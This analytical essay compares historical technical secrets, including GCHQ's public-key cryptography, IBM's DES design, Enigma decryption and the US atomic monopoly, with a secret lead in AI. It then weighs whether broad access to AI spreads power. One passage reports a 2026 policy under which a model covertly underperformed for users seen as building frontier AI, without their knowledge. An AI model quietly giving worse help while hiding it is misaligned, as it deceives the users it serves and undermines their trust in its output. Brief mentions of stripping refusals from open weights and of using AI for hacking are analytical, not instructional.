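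GCHQ had kept its secret for almost 28 years, with very little visible benefit. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier points out that its staff didn't think of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, because people securing an army don't think about the problems of business and private communication. He also says they didn't see their invention as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, but this is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which starts with that problem. Ellis deliberately left out any applications, so GCHQ may have used the work privately. But academics and companies that could discuss the idea openly found far more uses for it.

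The United States had a more valuable secret in the same field. In the early 1970s a team at the computer company IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the American government adopted in 1977. By 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. The trick depends on an operation written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they are different and 0 if they are the same. A cipher like DES mixes the key k into the message with this operation, and

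(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out of the difference between two messages, so the attacker can follow that difference into the next step of the cipher without knowing the key. Some differences are more likely than others to appear in the output, and with enough pairs of messages the attacker can use these patterns to work out the key.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that he and his IBM colleagues designed DES to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis. They published the whole algorithm but not their reasons for the design. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, they concluded that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack and weaken the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

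Researchers still worked out several of the design rules by studying the tables in the published algorithm, and many suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness. In 1988, Bert den Boer used some of the ideas behind the attack to break the Japanese cipher FEAL. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) report that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. They broke a version with half the usual number of rounds in two minutes on a personal computer. To break full DES, an attacker would need the target to encrypt about 2^47 chosen messages, which is infeasible in practice.

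Coppersmith told them that his team had known about the attack all along, but only after they had published. So for about sixteen years, the Americans could probably have used it against ciphers whose designers had never heard of it. Nobody has published evidence of how often they did, if at all.

### Enigma, a secret that was risky to use

During the Second World War, the German armed forces encrypted their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England built on earlier Polish work and, from the spring of 1940, regularly read some of these messages. The intelligence they produced was known as Ultra. Hinsley (1992) says in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that it contributed almost nothing for the first year, partly because Britain lacked people who knew how to use it and secure ways of getting it to commanders.

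Bletchley broke the German naval Enigma in June 1941, and the Admiralty began steering convoys away from submarines. U-boats had sunk an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month over the previous four months, but from July to December the average fell to 120,000. Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley, cites a calculation that, allowing for the growing number of U-boats, Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, in those six months. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* records his judgement that the war would have lasted at least one more year without Ultra, and perhaps two. He warned that such estimates require guessing how an imaginary war would have gone, but the effect on convoys is much easier to establish than the effect on the whole war.

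Every use of Ultra risked giving it away. If a convoy always turned in time, or a warship always found the supply ships it was hunting, the Germans might suspect that their codes had been broken. Before attacking a ship that decrypts had located, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane over it so that the crew would blame the plane. They still nearly lost Ultra. The online encyclopedia entry *Boniface (cover name)* describes how some U-boats escaped from a British warship that had appeared unexpectedly. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered a review of Enigma's security. The reviewers concluded that the machine was secure, but he changed the settings anyway, and Bletchley could read nothing for a while.

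A rival can also respond to the damage a secret does without discovering the secret. In late 1941, Ultra helped the British sink so many of the ships supplying German forces in North Africa that Germany sent more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean. The losses were reason enough to do this, even without any suspicion that Enigma had been broken. According to Hinsley, the reinforcements neutralised the British base at Malta and cancelled out the value of the decrypts about shipping.

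After the war, officials wanted to protect their methods from future enemies. They also worried that Germans would claim not to have been fairly beaten. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) quotes a July 1945 warning from Britain's main intelligence committee that the existence of Ultra intelligence should "NEVER be disclosed". The committee feared that historians who compared British and German records would notice how fast the Allies had reacted. So the government told its official historians about Ultra and made them sign an undertaking to conceal it. It also had senior figures' memoirs vetted.

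Tens of thousands of people knew that the Allies had broken Enigma, and they kept quiet for almost thirty years. A Polish book described the codebreaking in 1967, but hardly anyone abroad noticed. A French book followed in 1973. The general public learned of it in 1974, when the British government let a former RAF officer, F. W. Winterbotham, publish *The Ultra Secret*.

### What made the difference

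In the table, cases of rediscovery have two lengths, because the holder's advantage ended years before it admitted having one.

| Secret and holder | Kind of secret | Years kept | How it ended | What the holder gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forceps: the Chamberlen family | Method | About 100, from the early 1600s to the early 1700s | Other practitioners introduced similar instruments | Large fees and a family fortune |
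| Porcelain: Chinese potters | Method | About 1,000 from Europe; less from Korea and Japan | Reinvention in Dresden, 1708–09 | A long-lasting export trade |
| Porcelain: Augustus the Strong | Method | About 10 | Staff left for Vienna, 1717–18 | Prestige, and perhaps a profit |
| Public-key cryptography: GCHQ | Existence and method | 6 until rediscovery, almost 28 until disclosure | American academics published in 1976–77; GCHQ followed in 1997 | Little that anyone has shown |
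| Differential cryptanalysis: IBM and the NSA | Existence and method | About 16 until publication, 18 until IBM's team admitted it | Academics rediscovered it by 1990 | A stronger DES, and possibly access to other ciphers |
| Reading Enigma: Britain and its allies | Existence and use | 34, from 1940 to 1974 | A former officer published a book | Hundreds of ships saved, and perhaps a shorter war |

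The number of people who know a secret is a poor guide to how long it lasts. It took only three employees to bring the secret of making porcelain to Vienna, while tens of thousands of people kept quiet about Ultra, the wartime codebreaking programme. This is partly because of what people could do with the knowledge. Stöltzel, one of the three employees, could earn a living from his in another city, whereas retired codebreakers had a story to tell but a legal duty to keep it secret. AI researchers are in Stöltzel's position, since a rival company will pay a great deal for someone who knows how to train a better model.

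How long a secret lasted can also be misleading if nobody was trying to discover it. Europeans began serious attempts to make porcelain only in the sixteenth century, so they were really searching for perhaps 150 of the thousand years the secret lasted. GCHQ's advantage in public-key cryptography ended soon after a few academics took up the problem. Several AI companies are now working on nearly the same problems with nearly the same methods, so a discovery at one of them probably won't stay secret for long, even if nobody leaks it.

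A model that a company uses only in-house is like the forceps, because customers see the finished work but not the tool. Using the model for private research would also attract little attention. Using it to win every trade in a market or to break into other companies' networks would be more like sinking every supply ship, because the victims would look for an explanation.

### What secrecy costs other inventors

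The best data on the harm done by secrecy come from the United States in the Second World War. From July 1940 the patent office could order an inventor to keep an application secret. An inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, be imprisoned for up to two years. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in 25 applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 the government cancelled all but a few hundred of the orders, most of which concerned nuclear energy.

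The mass cancellation gave the economist Daniel Gross something close to an experiment. Comparing secret patents directly with others would be misleading, because officials had picked out the important ones. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compares long periods of secrecy with short ones instead. An invention filed in 1940 might have been secret for five years by the time the orders ended, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year he measures how often later patents cited the secret inventions, relative to open ones of the same type from the same year, and then calculates

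(secret − open) for 1945 filings − (secret − open) for 1940 filings

If secrecy holds back later work, this number should be positive. It was positive among inventors without contracts from the main wartime research office. Their secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, and by another of his estimates they received about 1.65 times as many citations.

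Gross finds no such effect for the office's contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. For everyone else, the gap was mostly in patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and it later faded. A few years' worth of work that should have built on these ideas never appeared, though the ideas themselves weren't forgotten.

Secrecy orders also hurt the inventors. Companies with a large share of their applications under these orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. The effect was largest for small companies without a government customer. Gross also searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then America's largest chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they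 were about as common as terms from the other patents.

As a security measure, the orders seem to have worked. New technical words from the titles of secret patents didn't become much more common in books and other patents until 1945. Gross can't be sure that every lost citation means a lost invention, because patents didn't list citations until 1947, and companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents. But the pattern is consistent across several measures, and he found little sign that officials had become choosier during the war.

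AI companies would avoid some of these harms. A wartime inventor under a secrecy order couldn't sell the invention and often had no use for it in-house. An AI company that withholds a model can use it the same day, and most of the harm falls on the outsiders who would have built on it. Gross suggests that established companies may even gain from secrecy if it hinders their competitors more than it hinders them. That gives a leading developer a reason to keep more secrets than would be good for the field.

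### What these cases leave out

The table includes only secrets that eventually came out, and others may have lasted much longer. Gross mentions two cryptographic patents from the wartime programme that stayed secret until 2000. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he wouldn't answer, so they couldn't tell whether the team had known a stronger one. Outsiders faced the same problem with the RSA rumours of 2026. The table also omits secrets that leaked within weeks, because historians rarely write about them. With both kinds missing, it can't give a typical lifetime for a technical secret.

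A more basic difference from AI is that none of these inventions could help invent its successor. Donaldson calls the Chamberlens' forceps "a crude affair". The family had a century to improve them and apparently didn't get far. Once the design was public, other doctors made the forceps longer and added a curve that made them easier to use.

Among past technical secrets, the breaking of Enigma at Bletchley Park comes closest to one that helped its holders make further advances. German operators sometimes sent the same message in two different keys, so reading one version gave the codebreakers the likely text of the other and helped them break it. Bletchley still needed thousands of people to turn one success into the next. A company with AI systems that can do research could improve its secret technology while keeping it hidden, with far fewer people.

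## What did the United States gain from its atomic monopoly?

For a little over four years, from its first atomic test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is the best-documented case of one holder keeping a powerful technology to itself. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) predicted that if the country kept its lead, its future would be "much safer" and the chances of preserving world peace would greatly increase.

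### What was secret and what was not

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 revealed the most important fact, that an atomic bomb could be built. Six days later the government published an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth that described the main sites and the basic physics. According to the Nuclear Museum, the historian Alex Wellerstein sees a tension between openness and secrecy in the report. Groves backed publication to justify the project's cost and to set clear limits on what people could discuss.

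He also thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem at the Hanford reactors, where by-products of the reaction had "poisoned" it. Groves cut this from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and saw what he wanted to hide.

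The design details, the production methods and the number of bombs stayed secret. So did a series of deals that gave Groves control of nearly all the world's known uranium. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act, which put a civilian commission in charge and created a class of secret called "restricted data" for information about nuclear weapons. The law also cut Britain off from this information, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

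Secrecy had already alerted a Soviet physicist to the programme. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. They published the result abroad, and nobody responded. Two years later Flerov, by then a Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's anniversary profile, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too.

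Physicists normally published everything. When Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, first suggested keeping nuclear research secret in the 1930s, his colleagues found the idea "entirely alien", as Physics Today (1976) recounts. The whole field was therefore unlikely to go quiet at its most exciting moment without a reason. Flerov was right, but Soviet spies had already told Moscow more than he could infer, and it is unclear how much his letter influenced Stalin.

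### How long did people expect the monopoly to last?

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research office, and his colleague James Conant advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many of the forecasts that followed. The table compares some of them with the date of the Soviet test.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Date implied | Error |
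|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Within four years | By September 1948 | About 1 year too early |
| Szilard, October 1945 | Perhaps six years | October 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Groves, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | Five years | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
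| Groves, June 1948 | At least ten years from August 1945, even with complete American blueprints | 1955 or later | At least 6 years too late |
| CIA, September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | Mid-1953 | About 4 years too late |

Groves had more secret information than anyone, yet his estimate of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb was the furthest off. Gordin explains that Groves knew how hard it had been to build the factories, had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and knew that his uranium deals covered 97% of the known supply. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find good uranium of its own, but the project's secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly.

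The physicists' forecasts were more accurate, but partly by luck. Gordin points out that the obstacles Groves described, such as scarce uranium and ruined industry, did slow the Soviet project the most. Groves had not allowed for Stalin's ability to force a starving country to pay for a bomb. The forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb", from understanding the physics to owning a stockpile, and many kept predicting a Soviet bomb in "five years" as the years passed.

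### Spies, scientists and uranium

Soviet agents penetrated the Manhattan Project deeply. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was nearly a copy. He also told them that plutonium atoms split on their own often enough to cause trouble in a bomb. Soviet scientists couldn't have measured this because they had no plutonium yet.

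Even so, in Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway, a Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without the stolen documents, though more slowly. By 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had used a paper openly published by Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, to calculate that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. Work like this also enabled Soviet scientists to understand the stolen documents.

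Good intelligence also did not help the Soviet Union until its leaders acted on it. In October 1941 a spy sent Moscow a secret British report explaining that a bomb was feasible and could be ready within a few years. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin did not order a research project until September 1942, and in early 1945 the project still employed no more than about 1,000 people.

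Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. The Soviet Union had mined no uranium ore before 1942 (Medvedev 2015, *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*), and in August 1945 its leaders didn't know where they would get enough. A search party had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which by one estimate saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Then in 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Groves's near-monopoly on uranium failed because the metal is fairly common and hardly anyone had looked for it before the war.

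Stolen drawings couldn't solve the production problems either. The Soviets had to close their first plutonium reactor for a year, and they made no highly enriched uranium, the other possible bomb fuel, until 1951. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had promised a bomb in 1947, so the test that shocked Washington came two years late. Spying saved the Soviets design work and some false starts, but the date of the test depended mostly on the supply of fuel. American secrecy protected the bomb's design, which was easier to copy than the industry that made the fuel.

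### Why the monopoly did not become domination

In January 1946 American planners picked 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them as a reserve. At the end of that year the country had about seven. Groves kept the number secret even from the planners. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and for some time the bases the bombers were supposed to use had no equipment for loading the bombs.

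Holloway describes a study from a Russian weapons laboratory which concluded that the United States couldn't have won a war against the Soviet Union even in 1953, when it had about 1,000 atomic bombs. By 1957, with about 5,000 weapons, including far more powerful hydrogen bombs, it could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. Holloway had seen only a report of the study, but on these figures the monopoly ended years before the United States had enough weapons to exploit it.

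American planners also didn't know where the Soviet nuclear plants were, which made them hard to destroy. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after the war, far more than the Western allies had in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe think an American attack would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of Europe lasting at least a year, with perhaps millions of deaths among America's allies.

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union anyway, or at least threaten to. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop it from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed warning Moscow that American planes would bomb its nuclear plants unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. One listener remembered him calling for a nuclear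 attack before it was too late. They argued that war would come eventually and would be much worse once both sides had the bomb.

President Truman never took this advice. The public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would betray American principles. Many also thought they had plenty of time before the Soviets built a bomb. Groves's bad forecast may therefore have helped keep the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that reliable news of Soviet progress could have brought the country closer to a strike. Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the monopoly was over.

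The bomb was also of little use in diplomacy. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped it would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but by December 1945 he had found it didn't help and adopted a more cooperative plan. Stalin said atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He thought giving way to American pressure would only invite more of it, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin while the United States still had its monopoly. He wanted to avoid a war but didn't believe the Americans would start one.

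The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians still argue about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war that same week. It also made the United States government more comfortable about bringing its troops home from Europe. But Stalin expected the next big war in twenty or thirty years and didn't want one sooner, so there may have been no Soviet attack for the bomb to deter. The most lasting gain was probably industrial. The United States had built its factories first and kept expanding them, so for much of the 1950s the Soviet stockpile was only about a tenth the size of the American one. Even with that advantage, Washington couldn't dictate Soviet policy.

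### The offer to give it up

Some of the people most closely involved with the bomb never thought the United States should keep it to itself. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project and start talks on controlling it. They refused. Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his book but later changed his mind. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, though telling him earlier might have reduced the mistrust.

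In March 1946 a group of experts, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, drew up the Acheson–Lilienthal report for the State Department. They didn't believe that inspectors alone could prevent cheating, so they proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the plan's final stage.

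Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch added punishments for violations, barred any country from vetoing them, and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. He announced his version, the Baruch Plan, on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, with the veto left in place. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

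Each side wanted the other to go first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviets' only two bargaining chips were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to give up both while the United States went on making bombs. Inspection was also dangerous for them, because any search thorough enough to reassure Washington would reveal targets for American bombers.

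A better draft would probably have failed too. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

A company with a secret lead in AI would have some advantages that the United States lacked. It could use its system internally without revealing that the system exists, whereas the United States showed Stalin that the bomb worked by dropping it. A rival might therefore never get the shock that set off the Soviet crash programme. Publishing less would also reveal less now than it did in 1942, because AI companies already publish so little about their best models that rivals might not notice a further decline.

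Scarcity would also limit an AI company less, because it can copy a trained model onto all its chips, whereas the United States had to build each bomb separately. The company could use its advantage gradually, by winning a contract, influencing a vote or breaking into one network. Truman could use his bombs only by destroying cities, and the horror of that held him back. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little extra benefit once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

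In other ways an AI lead is harder to keep. The United States had one serious rival, which was recovering from an invasion and had to build an entire industry. A leading AI company has several rivals, which are already equipped and usually only months behind. Theft would also do more damage to the lead. The Soviets still needed four years to make the fuel after Fuchs gave them a design, while someone who stole a model's weights would need only chips to run it.

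Chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium, and they may be easier to control, because a country can find new uranium by prospecting but has to build an advanced chip factory. Export controls might therefore hold back a foreign competitor for longer than Groves's uranium deals did. They would not help one American company stay ahead of another, since both can buy from the same suppliers.

A company also lacks the army, the tax base and the power to jail leakers that the American government had in 1945, and its own government can regulate it or take it over. If the United States couldn't turn four years of sole possession of the bomb into control over a weaker rival, a company would struggle to do so with a lead of four months, unless AI was much better than the bomb for gaining power without war. That could happen, for the reasons already given.

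An AI agreement would also be harder for outsiders to check. Governments can detect a nuclear test from abroad, and American officials knew about the first Soviet test within weeks. Training a model leaves no such trace. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that limited, targeted controls on superintelligent AI may be more achievable than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear record gives this some support. The Baruch Plan failed, but in 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body that tries to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

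## Does broad access spread power?

Many people in AI want the technology to spread, because they think the best protection against one company or country with an overwhelming system is for everyone else to have one too. Governments have taken the opposite approach to nuclear weapons, which they have spent eighty years trying to keep from spreading.

The argument for broad access starts from the fact that power is relative. A company with a superb AI lawyer has little power over opponents who have the same lawyer. If thousands of businesses, universities, newspapers and governments run comparable systems, someone who tries to seize power by hacking will face defences that equally good systems helped to build. Users who compare notes may notice if a developer has tilted a model in its own favour. Profits go to anyone with a good idea for using AI, as well as to the company that trained it.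 None of this requires the people at the top to be honest, which is an advantage over any plan that relies on a few well-supervised companies.

### Who makes this case, and do they still believe it?

In its founding statement of December 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) now has "as possible" instead of "as is possible safely".

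OpenAI made a bigger change when it began promising to distribute the *benefits* of AGI instead. An early mission page promised to spread them as widely as possible. By 2024, according to *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), the mission was only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". A company can share the benefits of a system and still keep the system, much as a state can pay its citizens an oil dividend and keep the wells. The citizens are richer, but they have no more power over the state, because it can stop paying.

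Sam Altman still argues for wide access. In July 2026 he called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing", as Big Technology reports, and in November he said it wouldn't be good for only OpenAI to have superintelligence, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*. He proposes several competing AI efforts, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. That would prevent a monopoly, but half a dozen companies could still hold nearly all the power. OpenAI has two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. The company keeps the weights of its best models private.

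Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the most detailed case for broad access. He wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) in response to proposals to license the development of frontier models. He reasons that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that is useless to blackmailers, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep people away from the full model and sell them a narrow service. In his view, this would make the staff who have the full model far more powerful than everyone else, and anyone who wants power would try to train such a model, steal one or get a senior job at a company that has one. Howard expects the rich and the ruthless to succeed. He would regulate harmful uses and leave development alone. He still held this view in June 2026, when he wanted to "democratize"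 even AI systems that improve themselves, in a thread that Willison quotes.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offers a more cautious version of this argument. In one essay, he welcomed most new technology but urged care with AI (Fortune, 2023). His philosophy, d/acc, stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). It holds that people should speed up technologies that help with defence more than those that help with attack, and avoid putting anyone in charge of them all. According to Unchained, his example is Switzerland, where mountains made attack difficult and local self-government could survive.

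Buterin still wants power to spread. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes a later essay in which he recommends building tools that plug into a dominant company's platform without its permission. But he doesn't want everyone to have unrestricted access immediately. If liability rules proved too weak, he would accept a system in which the largest AI computers need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. Bitcoinist reports that this system could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

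Meta's case for open weights is partly commercial. In a public letter of July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that they would keep power out of the hands of a few companies and save Meta from depending on a rival's closed model. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. But in 2026 Meta signed a joint letter against restrictions on open weights, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026), Anthropic was the only major lab that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter. Platformer points out that the policies in a recent Zuckerberg essay fit Meta's interests closely, including legal protection for distillation, which lets Meta learn from the frontier labs' models. Zuckerberg may still be right about openness, but Meta may stop supporting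 it if it no longer has commercial reasons to.

### What each kind of access transfers

"Access" can mean anything from using a chat window to voting on how a company trains its next model. The table lists types of access roughly in order of how much power they give, from least to most.

| Form of access | What the user gains | What the developer can withdraw | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
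| Chatbot | Answers, within the developer's rules | The whole service, at any time | Every conversation |
| API access | The model inside the user's own products, working on thousands of tasks at once | The account, the price or the model version | Every request, though a contract may limit what it keeps |
| API access without safeguards | Abilities the developer normally blocks, such as advanced hacking | The same as with ordinary API access | Every request, and it will probably watch more closely |
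| Open weights | A permanent copy to study, retrain and strip of its refusals | Future versions only | Nothing, if the user runs the model elsewhere |
| Weights with compute | Many copies at once, and the means to build on the model | Future versions only, though a landlord can take back rented chips | Nothing, though a landlord sees how much computing the user does |
| A say in training | Influence over how the model treats everyone | The say itself, unless a contract or law protects it | What the user asked for |

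Opening the weights increases outsiders' power the most, because the developer can no longer take the model back. Howard adds that people with the weights can study how the model works inside and fine-tune it for new tasks, so they can also build the next model faster than people who only send it questions.

The order isn't the same for everyone. A hospital with no data centre may get more from an API than from weights it can't run. A say in training can also give people very little power. In 2023 Anthropic helped about 1,000 Americans draft principles for an AI model, then trained one on them as an experiment, but it had no duty to use the result in its products.

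### When the supplier changes its mind

A business that relies on an API can lose access because of who buys the business. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, a coding software company. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, and Windsurf got Claude back after a different company bought it. SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models, later bought Cursor, another coding company, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models.

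These decisions were understandable, since few companies want to supply a rival. But they weaken the idea that customers with API access can check a developer's power, because the customers who become serious rivals are the most likely to lose that access.

A developer can also weaken its service without telling the customer. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the model would give less effective help to people who seemed to be building frontier AI models, and that users would not be able to see this happening. Willison quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers were furious, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objects less to the policy than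 to Anthropic's belief that it had the right to make the decision itself.

The affair counts against the premise that many users will notice abuses. People learned about these limits because Anthropic published them. A customer who got a poor answer about chip design would probably have assumed the question was too hard for the model, and customers comparing answers would have found it very hard to detect an effect on three requests in ten thousand. Someone running open weights would have a fixed copy to test, which no developer could quietly change.

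Howard responded with a rule for any lab that says it wants to slow down self-improving AI. The lab with the best model would not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. He says the frontier then wouldn't advance "by definition", but it could, because the second-best lab could use the leader's model to overtake the leader. The rule would still do a lot to stop one lab from pulling far ahead, which seems to be what he cares about most.

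### The same model on 24 chips and on 24,000

Personal computers took power away from mainframe owners because computers became small and cheap. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that AI is moving the other way, into ever larger data centres. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, Howard himself complained that even after compression, the smallest, with 109 billion weights, was too big for a pair of top gaming chips (quoted in Willison, *Initial impressions of Llama 4*).

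Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 26 times as many. It uses only 104 billion of them at each step, which keeps the computation down, but a machine needs all of them in memory to run it at a useful speed. At four bits per weight, they take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

A user needs 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to store the model, and perhaps 24 to have enough memory left to run it.

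Suppose a small firm has 24 chips and a large company has 24,000. Both download the same model, which needs 24 chips to run 50 agents at once, so the small firm can run 50 agents and the large company 50,000. These figures are invented to compare the two on different kinds of work.

| Task | Small firm | Large company | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft one contract (one agent, one hour) | 1 hour | 1 hour | None |
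| A research project of 10,000 agent-hours, 100 of which one agent must do in sequence | 298 hours | About 100 hours | 3 times |
| Search 100,000 files for a security flaw, at one agent-hour per file | 2,000 hours, or 83 days | 2 hours | 1,000 times |

Neither the small firm nor the large company can shorten the first 100 hours of the research project by adding agents. The remaining 9,900 agent-hours take the small firm 9,900 / 50 = 198 hours and the large company about 12 minutes.

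Equal access to a model therefore gives people nearly equal power when one good answer is enough, as in preparing for a court case or checking a politician's figures, but very unequal power when the work divides into thousands of separate pieces. If both sides search those files in random order for the same flaw, one to repair it and the other to exploit it, the small firm finds it first about once in 2,000 attempts. Hacking, surveillance and personalised propaganda, which are among the main ways a small group could misuse AI, can all be divided this way.

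Zuckerberg treated this inequality as a benefit. He argued in 2024 that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions with more compute can keep smaller criminals in check. That works if the party with the most compute is on the public's side, but a dangerous party with the most compute would have the same advantage over everyone else.

Money already divides users in much the same way. By late August, the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents had reached about $600 a day. At that rate, a working year of 250 days comes to $150,000. A customer with a $20-a-month subscription spends $240 a year, about 600 times less, even if both use the same model.

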